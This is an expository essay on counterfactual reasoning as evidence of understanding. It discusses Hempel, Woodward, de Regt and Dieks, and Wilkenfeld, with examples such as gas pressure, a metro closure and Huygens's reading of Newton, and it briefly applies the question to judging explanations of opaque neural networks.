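# Counterfactual reasoning as evidence of understanding, and its use in judging explanations of opaque systems

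## Understanding, explanation and what-if questions

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. Many philosophers think that a person who cannot say how a system would behave under changed conditions does not really understand it, however many facts she has learned about it. Computer scientists use a similar idea to judge explanations of neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. They check whether people who have read an explanation can predict what the network would do with a different input.

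A mechanic who understands engines can open the bonnet of a car she has never seen, find her way around, and say what changing one part would do to the others. Just as importantly, she can say which changes would make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses such a mechanic to illustrate the view, shared by Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld, that people who grasp how things connect can do things in thought that others cannot, such as drawing new inferences and handling new cases.

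Someone who has memorised the manual for one engine, by contrast, knows the firing order and the name of every part, and everything he believes about the engine is true. But unless the manual covers it, he can't explain how a different engine works or say what would happen if the timing belt slipped by a tooth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* draws the same contrast with a student who memorises facts from a textbook. It is much easier to imagine someone who knows a lot and understands little than someone who understands a lot and knows hardly anything.

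### Two kinds of understanding

Two kinds of understanding matter here. Understanding-why is understanding why a particular thing is so, such as why a house burned down or why an engine stalled. Objectual understanding is understanding a whole subject, object or system, such as engines or the American presidency. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Grimm suggests thinking of what is understood in the second case as a structure whose parts depend on one another.

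Both differ from knowing that something is so. I can know that my house burned down and have no idea why. If I blame an arsonist when the cause was faulty wiring, I still do not understand why it burned down. People also say "I understand that the meeting is at two", but this usually just means that they know it.

The mechanic has objectual understanding of engines, and she uses it to work out why a particular car has broken down. But a person can understand why something happened without much objectual understanding. Someone who knows almost nothing about tumble-dryers can still understand that one won't start because it isn't plugged in.

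Philosophers disagree about how much understanding why something happened requires beyond knowing why. Bradford Skow describes a person who knows that the litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid. She knows why it turned red, but Skow denies that she understands why, since she has no idea how acid turns the paper red. Grimm thinks this standard is so demanding that it would rule out most everyday understanding. Someone who knows that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions seems to understand why, even without knowing any of the chemistry. Paulina Sliwa holds that such people do understand, but perhaps not very much. Her position seems the most reasonable of the three because it fits the way people talk about understanding something a little, or better than they used to.

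Alison Hills approaches the extra ingredient differently. Suppose a friend I trust tells me that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. I may believe all of this but have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. On Hills's account, I lack control over the connection, an ability to draw further inferences from it. The person with the engine manual also lacks this control.

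### Hempel's objection

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science were wary of basing anything on understanding, mainly for a reason Carl Hempel gave. On his account, a scientific explanation is an argument. Its premises are true and testable, at least one of them is a general law, and the fact to be explained follows from them with certainty or high probability. Hu (2021) gives an example in *Hempel on scientific understanding*: Jane has Down's syndrome because her cells have three copies of chromosome 21, and any infant whose cells have three copies has Down's syndrome.

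Hempel deliberately left the reader out of this account. In his 1965 collection, *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, he compared his models of explanation with the logician's concept of mathematical proof. A proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a given student can follow it. When the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed that a complete explanation relates its object to "the realm of understanding", Hempel replied that such phrases do not belong to the vocabulary of logic. They concern the psychology of explanation, or its pragmatics, meaning how particular people use and receive it.

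Judging explanations by the understanding they produce raises a serious worry. The same explanation can enlighten one person and not another, so its quality would seem to depend on the audience. Worse, bad explanations, such as conspiracy theories, can be very satisfying. Hempel wrote in 1966 that an answer may resolve someone's perplexity and still be inadequate for science, which needs claims open to objective test.

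Hempel did give understanding a role in explanation. Hu collects passages that show this, including one in which Hempel wrote that all scientific explanation "seeks to provide a systematic understanding of empirical phenomena". His position appears contradictory, because he held that a good explanation provides understanding, but also that understanding varies from person to person while the quality of an explanation does not. Hu proposes to resolve this by judging explanations by the understanding they would give ideal scientists, who can tell whether each premise is true, see whether the conclusion follows and apply the theory elsewhere. Any explanation that gave one of them understanding would give it to all of them. Hu admits that Hempel never made this argument, so it is better to treat it as a repair of Hempel's position than as a report of it.

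A different reply has had more influence. Michael Friedman pointed out in 1974 that knowledge has a psychological side too, since nobody knows what she does not believe, and few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. De Regt later separated the feeling of understanding, the "aha" experience, from genuine understanding, and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for the real thing. A tired mechanic may feel nothing in particular as she correctly diagnoses a fault. A crank may glow with insight. (Psychologists have found the feeling to be an unreliable guide.)

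I think this reply works, although it does not remove everything that troubled Hempel. Even without the feeling, understanding still varies between people. A mechanic may immediately follow an explanation that her customer can't. But the ability to read Greek also varies between people, and nobody thinks that makes it subjective, since we can test it by giving someone a page to read. If understanding is an achievement of this sort, there should be a comparable test for it, and questions about changed conditions are the obvious candidate.

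### Woodward's what-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward's theory of explanation centers on what-if questions, which he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Answering them requires counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different, such as "if the container had been larger, the pressure would have been lower". In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) argues that a successful explanation exhibits a pattern of counterfactuals that shows what the outcome depends on, and so lets us answer what-if questions.

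His main example is a gas in a rigid container. Somebody heats it and the pressure rises. To explain the new pressure we cite the new temperature, the fixed volume and the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature in kelvin. Hempel would have noted that the new pressure follows from the law and the conditions. Woodward accepts that, and adds that the same law tells us what the pressure would have been otherwise. Say the temperature went from 300 to 330 kelvin, so that the pressure rose by 10 per cent. Had it gone to 360, the pressure would have risen by 20 per cent. With twice the volume at 330 kelvin, the pressure would have been half what it was. The actual pressure takes its place among the possible ones, and we can see what decides between them.

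An example that Woodward takes from Wesley Salmon shows why this addition is needed. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant; Mr Jones is a man who regularly takes birth control pills; therefore Mr Jones fails to get pregnant. If we count the generalisation as a law, the argument meets Hempel's requirements, but it doesn't explain why Jones fails to get pregnant. On Woodward's account, this is because the outcome does not depend on the pills, since Jones would still not have become pregnant if he had stopped taking them.

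Not every true counterfactual provides an explanation. Suppose that falling atmospheric pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings, and that barometers have no effect on the weather. In one sense, if the barometer were falling, a storm would be coming, but the reading does not explain the storm. Woodward's test is to imagine setting the reading independently of the pressure, for example by having a random number generator choose high or low and nailing the dial in place. The setting would make no difference to whether storms occur.

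This is an intervention: a change made to one part of a system from outside, leaving the rest to respond. Woodward's full definition has four conditions, which a drug trial makes easier to follow. The researcher's decision to give a patient the drug is an intervention, for the purpose of finding out whether the drug aids recovery, if:

1. the decision changes whether the patient takes the drug, and the change is due entirely to that decision;
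2. the claim under test predicts that this change will make a difference to recovery;
3. the decision affects recovery only by way of the drug (a patient who recovers because joining the treatment group made her hopeful would spoil the trial);
4. the decision does not go together with other causes of recovery, as it would if the researcher gave the drug mainly to the healthier patients.

An intervention need not involve a human being or be possible in practice. We can ask, for example, what orbit a planet would follow if its star were twice as heavy. Woodward calls a counterfactual "active" when an intervention makes its "if" clause true, and he holds that active counterfactuals are the ones that matter for explanation. Someone who had only watched barometers could answer many ordinary questions about storms correctly, but would go wrong once somebody fixed the dial in place. So when we test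 someone with what-if questions, the choice of questions matters a great deal.

What-if answers also hold only over a limited range of changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spring that pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. This rule holds for moderate stretches but fails once the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravity holds over a far wider range of changes, though not all of them. Woodward calls this stability under changes invariance. It comes in degrees, so explanations can be better or worse depending on how many what-if questions they let us answer. This makes Skow's litmus case less puzzling. Someone who knows only that acid turned the paper red can say that it would not have turned red without the acid, while a chemist can answer dozens of such what-if questions.

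Woodward offers his theory as an account of causal explanation only, and leaves open whether there are other kinds. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*, raises a case from quantum mechanics, where measurements on two separated particles can show correlations that nobody can produce or alter by intervening on either particle. Philip Kitcher's rival theory, on which explaining a fact means fitting it into a unified body of knowledge, can accommodate this case. The claim that all explanation answers what-if questions about interventions is therefore too strong, or at least nobody has shown it to be true. The restriction to causal explanation matters little for engines and for most of what follows.

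Woodward's theory is about explanations, and a person can possess an explanation without being able to use it. Grimm fills this gap by suggesting that someone who understands a system has something like a map of what depends on what, whose entries can take different values. On his account, taking in the map properly requires being able to anticipate how changing one entry would, or would not, alter the rest, which the manual-reader cannot do with only a list of the current values.

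### Neural networks, and the question they sharpen

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a stored weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed formula to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, such as a verdict on whether a photograph shows a cancerous mole. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, usually by adjusting them bit by bit until the outputs match the correct answers on a large set of examples. Anyone who has the file can read all of these weights, or parameters. But Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that scientists who know all the parameters still do not understand how the network behaves, because so many units interact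 that nobody can easily match their activity with features people recognise in the data. They also apply to networks Paul Humphreys's idea, developed for computer simulations, that a computation is opaque when it has too many relevant steps for a person to follow in reasonable time. A system is opaque, then, when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its workings.

Some what-if questions about a network are very easy to answer, even if the network is opaque. Anyone who can run it can change the photograph, run it again and see what the output would have been. The answer will be right, but the person may have no idea why. It seems odd to credit her with what the mechanic achieved, even though she answered the questions we asked just as well.

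Correct what-if answers might constitute understanding, be evidence of it, or be neither. Woodward faced a similar question about causation when a referee suggested that checking whether one thing changes under an intervention on another is merely a good way to find out whether the first depends causally on the second, and does not capture what causation is. Woodward replied that this complaint would be fair if anyone had an independent account of causation, but that nobody does. The same reply is harder to make about understanding, because independent accounts of it exist. Kareem Khalifa, for example, holds that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation, and that the abilities involved are nothing special. If he is right, good what-if answers are at most evidence that someone has that knowledge.

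The two accounts that philosophers cite most often on the other side both centre on an ability. For de Regt and Dennis Dieks, it is the ability to see what a theory implies without calculating. For Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), it is having a mental representation that one can change in useful ways. Neither account quite equates understanding with getting the answers right. How closely each one links the two affects what we may conclude when someone reads an explanation of a neural network and then predicts its outputs correctly. If right answers constitute understanding, the test has measured understanding directly. If they are evidence of it, the test can mislead, and we need to know when. If they are neither, a high score shows that the reader can predict the network, which may be useful to know, but leaves open whether she understands it.

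## De Regt and Dieks: seeing what a theory implies without calculating

Woodward's what-if answers about the heated gas came from putting numbers into the ideal gas law. A physicist can also see roughly what a gas will do without numbers. She pictures it as a huge number of molecules flying around in a closed container and bouncing off the walls. Each bounce gives the wall a small push, and the pressure is the combined force of these pushes per unit area of wall.

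Suppose someone heats the gas while the container stays the same size. The physicist can reason as follows:

1. Heating the gas makes its molecules move faster on average.
2. A faster molecule pushes the wall harder when it hits.
3. It also crosses the container sooner, so it hits the walls more often.
4. The walls therefore receive more pushes, and harder ones, so the pressure rises.

Now suppose someone squeezes the gas into a smaller space while keeping its temperature the same. The molecules move no faster, so they hit the walls no harder. But more molecules are close to each patch of wall, so more of them hit it every second, and the pressure again rises. The University of Sydney's *2D Model of Gases* describes a classroom version in which students shake a box of ball bearings with a sliding lid and explain how harder shaking affects the pressure and volume.

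The exact calculation follows the same route. The derivation in ComPADRE's *Kinetic theory* multiplies the number of molecules that hit a wall in a short time by the force that each of them exerts. Dividing by the area of the wall gives

P = nmv²,

where P is the pressure, n the number of molecules per unit of volume, m the mass of one molecule and v² the average square of their speed towards the wall. Speed comes in twice because faster molecules hit both harder and more often, as in steps 2 and 3. The picture alone doesn't tell the physicist that doubling the speed quadruples the pressure, but it does tell her which way the pressure will go, and why.

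De Regt and Dieks base their account of understanding on seeing what a theory implies without calculating. Ducheyne (2009), in *Understanding (in) Newton’s Argument for Universal Gravitation*, quotes their comment that the purpose of such reasoning is to give us understanding "before we embark on detailed calculations". That understanding then gives the calculations direction.

### The two criteria

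Their paper, *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, circulated as a preprint from 2003 and appeared in the journal *Synthese* in 2005. It contains two linked criteria. According to the Criterion of Understanding Phenomena, scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. According to the Criterion for the Intelligibility of Theories, a theory T is intelligible for scientists in a context C when they "can recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

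The physicist who pictures molecules meets this second criterion for the kinetic theory of gases, the theory that a gas consists of particles in motion. "Qualitatively" means she must get the direction of a change right, but not its size. "Characteristic" presumably excludes consequences that any theory would share.

De Regt revised both criteria in his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, and restated them in *From Explanation to Understanding* (2019). A phenomenon now counts as scientifically understood if and only if it has an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. This criterion is meant to state exactly when scientists understand a phenomenon, whereas the 2005 version gave a condition under which they *can* understand it. The new criterion also requires an explanation that connects the theory to the phenomenon.

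De Regt changed the status of the intelligibility criterion more than its wording. The criterion now allows that a theory may be intelligible in only some of its formulations. More importantly, he calls it CIT₁ and says in a note that it is a sufficient but not necessary condition, and only one of many possible tests. The "if" in the 2005 version already permitted this reading, but a reader could easily have taken the criterion for a definition. He now defines intelligibility separately, as the value that scientists attribute to the qualities of a theory that make it easier to use.

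Anyone who passes the test finds the theory intelligible, but someone who fails may find it intelligible in another way. Kareem Khalifa, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that de Regt offers no other criteria, so it is hard to know what those other ways are. When the person runs a neural network on a changed photograph to see what the output would have been, she is doing an exact calculation, which doesn't meet CIT₁. But this alone doesn't show that she lacks understanding, because CIT₁ is only a sufficient condition.

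### A theory and its users

De Regt thinks a theory's intelligibility depends on whether its qualities suit the skills of the people who use it. A map's usefulness also depends partly on its reader: one hiker can see from the contour lines that a steep valley has a way out at the top, while another sees only brown squiggles. As de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) point out, a theory may explain a phenomenon, but understanding requires somebody who understands.

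A theory needs skilled users because mathematics alone is rarely enough to derive predictions from its laws. Newton's second law relates force, mass and acceleration, but Ducheyne, following Ronald Giere, notes that little follows from it until someone supplies a model of a particular system, such as a simple pendulum. That person has to decide which forces are acting and which of them are small enough to ignore.

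The same is true of gases. Kinetic theory represents a gas as particles obeying Newton's laws, but it doesn't specify how to model the particles. To derive Boyle's law, that pressure is inversely proportional to volume, physicists had to build the ideal gas model, which treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another between collisions. They later built others, including one that treats two-atom molecules as dumbbells. According to de Regt, these models involve idealisations and approximations that follow from neither the theory nor the data, so building them takes judgement. A scientist can exercise that judgement only with a theory she knows how to use.

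A scientist's context affects how well she can see what a theory implies. It includes her training, her background knowledge, and her beliefs about what the world is like and what a good theory looks like. The physicist Lord Kelvin thought that the test of understanding something in physics was whether we could make a mechanical model of it. Erwin Schrödinger insisted on theories that one can visualise. Some philosophers have identified understanding with unification, the fitting of many facts under a few principles, and others with knowing causes. De Regt and Dieks treat techniques such as visualisation and unification as "tools for understanding", as Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) explain in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, which applies the account to AI-assisted science. Each tool can help people see what a theory implies, but none is essential.

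De Regt and Dieks seem to have become more generous to the causal and unificationist views as they worked. In the abstract of a 2002 draft, *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, they criticize both views. In the abstract of the following year's version, they say their account reconciles the two. The later position is more attractive because it explains why each view is so persuasive about its own favourite examples. Causes make the gas easy to think about, since we can follow the effect of the heat on the molecules and of the molecules on the wall. Someone used to equations may not need this picture. She can look at P = nmv² and see immediately, without an exact calculation, that the pressure goes up with the speed.

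De Regt's main evidence that the useful tools vary comes from the history of physics. In his book he covers nearly three centuries and argues that mechanical models, visualisation and various metaphysical principles each helped physicists in some periods but not in others. Eighteenth-century chemists could find the phlogiston theory of burning intelligible because they mostly studied the qualities of substances rather than their weights (de Regt accepts that even a false theory can give understanding).

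*Technological Understanding* (2025) notes that the account lets standards of intelligibility, and so the understanding people achieve, differ between scientific communities. This variation need not revive Hempel's worry that understanding is subjective, because once we fix the theory and the people, there is a fact about whether they can say what heating does to the pressure. Scientific communities also teach the relevant skills and check whether students have acquired them.

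### From consequences to counterfactuals

Neither criterion mentions counterfactuals. The second requires scientists to recognise a theory's consequences, but some consequences simply describe how things are. Newton's theory implies, for example, that the spinning earth bulges at the equator. A student might recognise this without considering what shape the earth would have if it stopped spinning.

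Other consequences are general conditionals, such as "heating a gas at fixed volume raises its pressure". These are much closer to counterfactuals, so the difference is easy to miss in the gas example. But to work out whether the pressure in a particular tank would have been higher if somebody had left it in the sun, we have to judge whether the tank is rigid and sealed, whether the kinetic model fits the gas inside, and whether warming the tank would have had any other relevant effect, such as opening a safety valve.

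The conditional also has to be about what would happen under an intervention, and the criterion does not distinguish this kind from a conditional about what accompanies what. Anyone can recognise without calculating that falling barometers go with storms, but, as with Woodward's nailed dial, we cannot infer from this what would happen if somebody set the reading by hand.

Two reviewers of de Regt's book found this gap. Lawler (2018), in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, objects that CIT₁ commits de Regt to saying that citing a correlation can provide understanding. Khalifa raises the old puzzle of the flagpole. Given the height of the sun, we can infer a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but it seems wrong to say that the shadow explains the height. De Regt replies that in some contexts it does. On Woodward's theory it does not, because changing the shadow's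 length by waiting until evening does not change the pole's height.

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that de Regt doesn't need to defend the flagpole explanation. He could use a theory of explanation to determine what explains what, and use his own criterion only to determine whether an explanation gives understanding to the people who have it. For causes, he could use Woodward's theory of explanation. This combination would keep what is most plausible in de Regt's account, although he would have to give up his claim about shadows.

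It would also need the premise that using a theory properly to explain things involves drawing counterfactual inferences from it. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) states this premise. Its argument starts from de Regt's account, but for the premise it cites Woodward, Christopher Hitchcock, Brad Weslake and Grimm. It also builds on a 2024 benchmark that Barman and colleagues designed to test scientific understanding. The benchmark draws on a proposal by Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who in 2015 called correct what-if inferences "a natural measure of understanding" and suggested that the wider and more accurate people's inferences are, the deeper their understanding is.

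In the abstract of *Scientific understanding* (2015), De Regt writes that understanding phenomena consists in the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. This falls short of counterfactual reasoning, because someone can predict what will happen without being able to say what would have happened otherwise. Other writers extend the idea to counterfactuals without comment. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for instance, moves directly from qualitative reasoning to predicting how a target would behave in counterfactual scenarios.

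The premise is plausible for causal explanations. A physicist who could derive the actual pressure of a gas from kinetic theory, but had no idea what a hotter gas would do, would not be using the theory very well. The premise is less plausible for other kinds of explanation, and de Regt allows several. Adding it to his account of understanding therefore makes the account more testable, but possibly narrower.

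### Huygens and Newton

Christiaan Huygens, one of the most capable readers of Newton's *Principia*, thought its central idea absurd. Newton explained the motions of planets and falling bodies by an attraction that acts between all bodies across empty space. Huygens held that an intelligible cause of gravity could involve only bodies of various sizes and shapes, moving and pushing one another. In his own theory, published in 1690, a rapidly circling fluid of tiny particles pushes slower bodies towards the centre of the earth.

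Ducheyne argues that Huygens nevertheless understood Newton's theory very well, and his best evidence is a test that Huygens devised to decide between the two theories. In 1672 and 1673 Jean Richer had found that a pendulum that beats seconds has to be shorter at Cayenne, near the equator, than in Paris, which suggests that gravity is weaker at Cayenne. Huygens attributed the whole difference to the earth's rotation, which partly offsets gravity at the equator. On Newton's theory, rotation also flattens the earth. Since every particle of the earth attracts, the flattened shape makes the pull vary further with latitude. Newton's theory thus implies a bigger difference than Huygens's, so good enough measurements could settle the matter. (In the eighteenth century they did, in Newton's favour.)

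De Regt and Dieks wrote that scientific understanding requires the right combination of scientists' skills and "intelligibility-enhancing theoretical virtues". Ducheyne concludes that this condition is too strong. Huygens had the skills, but for him Newton's theory lacked the virtue that mattered most, a mechanical cause. If the condition were correct, Ducheyne argues, neither man could have understood the other's theory, and plainly they both did. Huygens could also calculate with attraction without first accepting it as intelligible.

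According to Ducheyne, de Regt told him in 2007 that the criterion covers only the first step in understanding a theory. This reply doesn't help much, since Huygens managed the first step too. A better reply is that Huygens *meets* the criterion. He could see which way the theory's consequences would go, so it was intelligible to him in de Regt and Dieks's sense, though not in his own. His complaint about attraction was that it had no mechanical cause, but he could still work with it.

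This reply preserves the criterion, but not the suggestion that a scientist must approve of a theory's basic ideas before she can understand it. It may also create a problem for the 2017 definition, which makes intelligibility a value that scientists attribute to a theory's useful qualities. Huygens was impressed by Newton's mathematics, and perhaps that is enough to meet the definition. If it isn't, he passes the test but doesn't meet the definition, and the test looks like the better guide. We would not usually deny that an atheist understands a theological doctrine she finds absurd if she can tell us accurately what follows from it.

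### Objections to the 2017 version

Lawler's most basic complaint is that de Regt confuses what people need to acquire understanding with what understanding is. People might come to understand something by having an explanation based on an intelligible theory, even if their understanding doesn't consist in having that explanation. De Regt gives a clearer answer in his 2019 paper than in the book. He classes his theory there as an "ability view", on which understanding is the cognitive skill people need to construct explanations.

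That answer also helps with another of her objections, which is that the 2017 criterion only requires an explanation of a certain kind to exist. An explanation nobody has read gives no one understanding, and the criterion doesn't specify who must have access to it, or how many people. We can repair this by relativising the criterion, so that a person or group understands a phenomenon if they have the explanation and the theory is intelligible to them. De Regt is mainly interested in scientific communities, which may be why he did not put it this way. Anyone who wants to test individual people will need the repaired version.

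Khalifa worries that the criterion is too permissive, because a just-so story made up to fit known facts could be consistent, fit the observations and be easy to follow. De Regt can reply that an intelligible theory must be usable for building models of new cases, and a story made up for one case usually isn't. This requirement excludes many just-so stories but perhaps not all of them. De Regt treats fit with observation and consistency as values that scientists may weigh differently, so someone defending a just-so story could excuse many of its failures by giving less weight to one of those values.

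A related difficulty is what it means for an explanation to be "based on" a theory. De Regt denies that scientists must derive the explanation from the theory, and he accepts loosely defined principles in psychology and sociology. Yet he excludes intelligent design, the view that a designer is responsible for features of living things, because its principles do not yield specific explanations that fit the facts. Khalifa doubts that the loose principles of the social sciences do much better at this. The gas models suggest a partial answer. An explanation is based on a theory when scientists used the theory to build the explanatory model, as they used kinetic theory to build the ideal gas model. On this view, some explanations depend more heavily on a theory than others, and some in the social sciences will be borderline cases.

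Khalifa also questions whether science aims at explanation for its own sake. An empiricist may hold that explanations matter only because they help us find theories that fit the observations. If that is right, de Regt cannot argue that science needs intelligible theories because it aims at explanations. But the point about models gives him another argument. Even a scientist who cares only about fitting the observations has to get predictions from her theories, so she needs theories she can use.

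Lawler also points out that neither criterion explains how understanding comes in degrees, as De Regt says it does. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's proposal would account for differences in how well people understand causal explanations, since one person may answer more what-if questions than another, and answer them more accurately. De Regt also calls understanding the product of explanation, although on his criterion some explanations produce none. Lawler suggests that he may mean only that an explanation *can* produce understanding, which seems the natural way to read him.

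Lawler's last objection is that De Regt describes CIT₁ as a way of testing whether a theory is intelligible, but it gives only a sufficient condition, so failing it cannot show that a theory is unintelligible. She is right, though a test can be useful even if only a pass is informative. For example, chatting easily in Greek for an hour shows that someone knows some Greek, even though staying silent wouldn't show that she knows none, since she may just be shy.

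She adds that recognising a theory's consequences seems to be a manifestation of its intelligibility rather than a condition for it. De Regt could agree. In 2019 he wrote that meeting CIT₁ "indicates" that scientists have insight into how a theory works and are therefore able to use it, which treats meeting CIT₁ as evidence. Treating it this way is also more cautious, because people can sometimes produce the right consequences without the insight. A student who has memorised "hotter gas, higher pressure" will give the same answer as a physicist who pictures the molecules. To tell them apart, we would have to ask about something the student hasn't memorised, such as what happens to the pressure if we heat the gas and let half of it escape.

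## Wilkenfeld: a mental representation that can be usefully changed

Daniel Wilkenfeld thinks that understanding something consists in being able to change one's mental representation of it in useful ways. Suppose a physicist wants to work out what happens to the pressure when somebody heats a gas and lets half of it escape. She can remove half the molecules from her picture of the gas and speed up the rest, and see that the first change lowers the pressure and the second raises it. A student who has only memorised "hotter gas, higher pressure" has nothing he can change in this way.

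In *Understanding as representation manipulability*, Wilkenfeld starts from two observations. The first is that understanding a thing has something to do with being able to manipulate it. For example, people who understand engines can usually make them run better. The second is that understanding is mental, so any manipulations it requires must be mental too. A mechanic who loses the use of her hands can no longer mend engines, but she understands them as well as before and can still tell an apprentice which bolt to loosen. Wilkenfeld concludes that understanding something involves "possessing a representation of x that could be manipulated in useful ways", where x is the thing understood.

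The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a fuller version, on which someone who understands an object must meet three conditions:

1. she possesses a mental representation of the object;
2. in the counterfactual situations that matter in the context, she could change this representation slightly;
3. the changed representation "enables efficacious inferences" about the object, or effective manipulations of it.

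### A traveller on the day a station closes

Imagine a city with three metro lines. The Red line runs north to south and the Blue line east to west, and they cross at Central. The Green line circles the middle of the city, crossing the Red line at Park, north of Central, and the Blue line at Market, east of Central. A woman who lives at the northern end of the Red line often visits her mother at the eastern end of the Blue line. She normally changes at Central. One morning Central is closed, so she takes the Red line to Park, the Green line to Market, and the Blue line from there.

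She can do this because she has a map of the metro in her head. Wilkenfeld defines mental representations as "computational structures with content that are susceptible to mental transformations", so a paper map in her pocket doesn't count, although reading it may give her a mental one. Her representation needn't look like a map. She might remember the order of the stations on each line. Her neighbour, who makes the same journey, has only memorised "Red to Central, then Blue for six stops". This is also a representation, at least of a route, but if he removes Central from it, he no longer has a route he can use.

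The word "counterfactual" in the definition describes what the traveller could do if the occasion arose. She already understands the metro on an ordinary morning, when every station is open, because she could cope if Central closed. The change to her mental representation also has to be slight. If she had to relearn the whole network, her success would be little evidence of what she understood before. Only some situations matter. We expect a commuter to cope with closures, missed trains and new destinations. We might expect a transport planner, but not a commuter, to say where the lines would run if the river had taken a different course.

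According to the encyclopedia, Wilkenfeld thinks the ability to change a representation is at least partly the ability to correct small mistakes in it and apply it to similar cases. If the traveller discovers that the Green line never stopped at Park, but at the next station along, she corrects a mistake in her map of the actual metro. If she wonders the night before how she would travel if Central closed, she changes her map to represent a metro that doesn't exist. Only the second change involves counterfactual reasoning. Wilkenfeld's definition therefore covers more than what-if questions, although the same map lets her do both here.

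Finally, the changed map has to be useful. The traveller's new route gets her to her mother's, and she can also work out that the Green line will be crowded and that people going from Market to the eastern end won't notice any difference. She can't do much to the metro itself, but a controller with a similar map could use it to decide where to turn the trains round. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context‑Sensitivity to Interests*, quotes a passage in which Wilkenfeld seems to require, in addition, that the mental ability would let the person manipulate the object itself "in the absence of interfering factors". This fits the injured mechanic, whose injury is the interfering factor, but it fits an astronomer less well, since it is odd to say that something is merely interfering with her ability to move stars. The "or" in the definition solves this problem, because she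 can still make good inferences about stars.

None of these conditions explicitly requires the representation to be accurate, which has led to a worry that a consistent delusion might count as understanding. In *Muddy understanding*, Wilkenfeld (2017) treats accuracy as a separate measure of how good someone's understanding is.

### The calculus student

The context determines which situations matter and how good the results have to be. Wilkenfeld's example, which Søndergaard also quotes, is a student who scored 4 on the Advanced Placement calculus test, an American school exam whose top mark is 5. She clearly understands calculus if she is applying for a summer internship for high-school students, but clearly doesn't if she is applying for a professorship in an elite mathematics department. If she is applying to the same department as a student, it isn't clear whether she understands calculus.

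The student and what is in her head are the same in all three cases, but the people judging her want to know different things. The firm might only care whether, having learned to find the highest point of one curve, she could do the same for a slightly different one. The professors would also want to know whether she can see what happens to a theorem without one of its assumptions. On Wilkenfeld's account, the context that counts is that of the person saying whether she understands, so the firm and the department can both be right about her even if they disagree.

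Wilkenfeld applies the point to himself in a later paper, *Understanding as Compression* (2019). A philosopher with a doctorate normally counts as understanding logic. But Wilkenfeld writes that if he were up for a job against a resurrected Alfred Tarski, one of the great logicians, it might be reasonable to say that Tarski is the one who really understands it.

J. Adam Carter objects that a more demanding context should lower the degree of understanding we credit someone with, rather than remove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this objection and illustrates it with a history student who understands his subject well enough for an introductory class. When we compare him with a panel of experts, saying that he understands history less well than they do seems more natural than saying that he doesn't understand it.

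That is often more natural to say, but it doesn't conflict with Wilkenfeld's verdict. A girl of 150 centimetres is tall in a class of eight-year-olds and short in a basketball team, though her height is the same in both. Bachmann, in *The Epistemology of Understanding*, treats understanding in much the same way. It comes in degrees, and to say outright that someone understands is to say that her understanding passes a threshold set by the speaker's context. So the history student can have some understanding of history, as Carter says, but too little for the experts to say simply that he understands it.

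The way people defend such claims also suggests that "understands" works like "tall". Carter's *Relativism, Knowledge and Understanding* discusses John MacFarlane's argument about knowledge. Joe says he knows that the bank is open on Saturday. Sarah, who has more at stake, later tells him that he didn't know. MacFarlane thinks Joe will defend his claim or withdraw it, but won't reply that he only meant he knew by low standards. But if the professors told the student's teacher that she didn't understand calculus, he could naturally reply that he had meant she understood it well for a seventeen-year-old.

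Unlike being taller, understanding something better than someone else can depend on the context. Søndergaard imagines someone with a broken computer who calls Ned, a technician, because Ned understands computers better than Ted, a software developer. The next day, at work, the same person recommends Ted for an app development project, saying that no one understands computers better than he does. Both judgements seem right. The context determines which abilities count, as well as how much of them is enough.

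Carter is therefore right that context can change the degree of understanding, but this doesn't rule out context also changing whether we should say that someone understands. His objection does reveal a gap in the 2013 definition, which covers whether someone understands but not who understands better. In 2019 Wilkenfeld instead started by defining better and worse understanding, and held that saying someone understands outright depends on these comparisons and on the context.

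### How the account differs from de Regt and Dieks's

The traveller understands her metro on Wilkenfeld's account, but she would not on de Regt and Dieks's if we applied it outside science, because she has no theory of metros. Søndergaard regards the demand for a theory as the main shortcoming of de Regt's view, and points out that even scientists often rely on models, equations, diagrams and images. De Regt could reply that he was only trying to explain scientific understanding, and that many of these diagrams and models come from theories. This is a fair defence of his account, but it leaves the traveller's understanding unexplained, even though she seems to cope with a closed station much as the physicist copes with half a tank of gas.

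Wilkenfeld also disagrees with De Regt and Dieks about what people manipulate. De Regt and Dieks describe a scientist who works with a theory and only has to recognise what follows from it. Wilkenfeld thinks she works with a representation of the thing she understands, and has to be able to change it. This brings his account closer to counterfactual reasoning than theirs.

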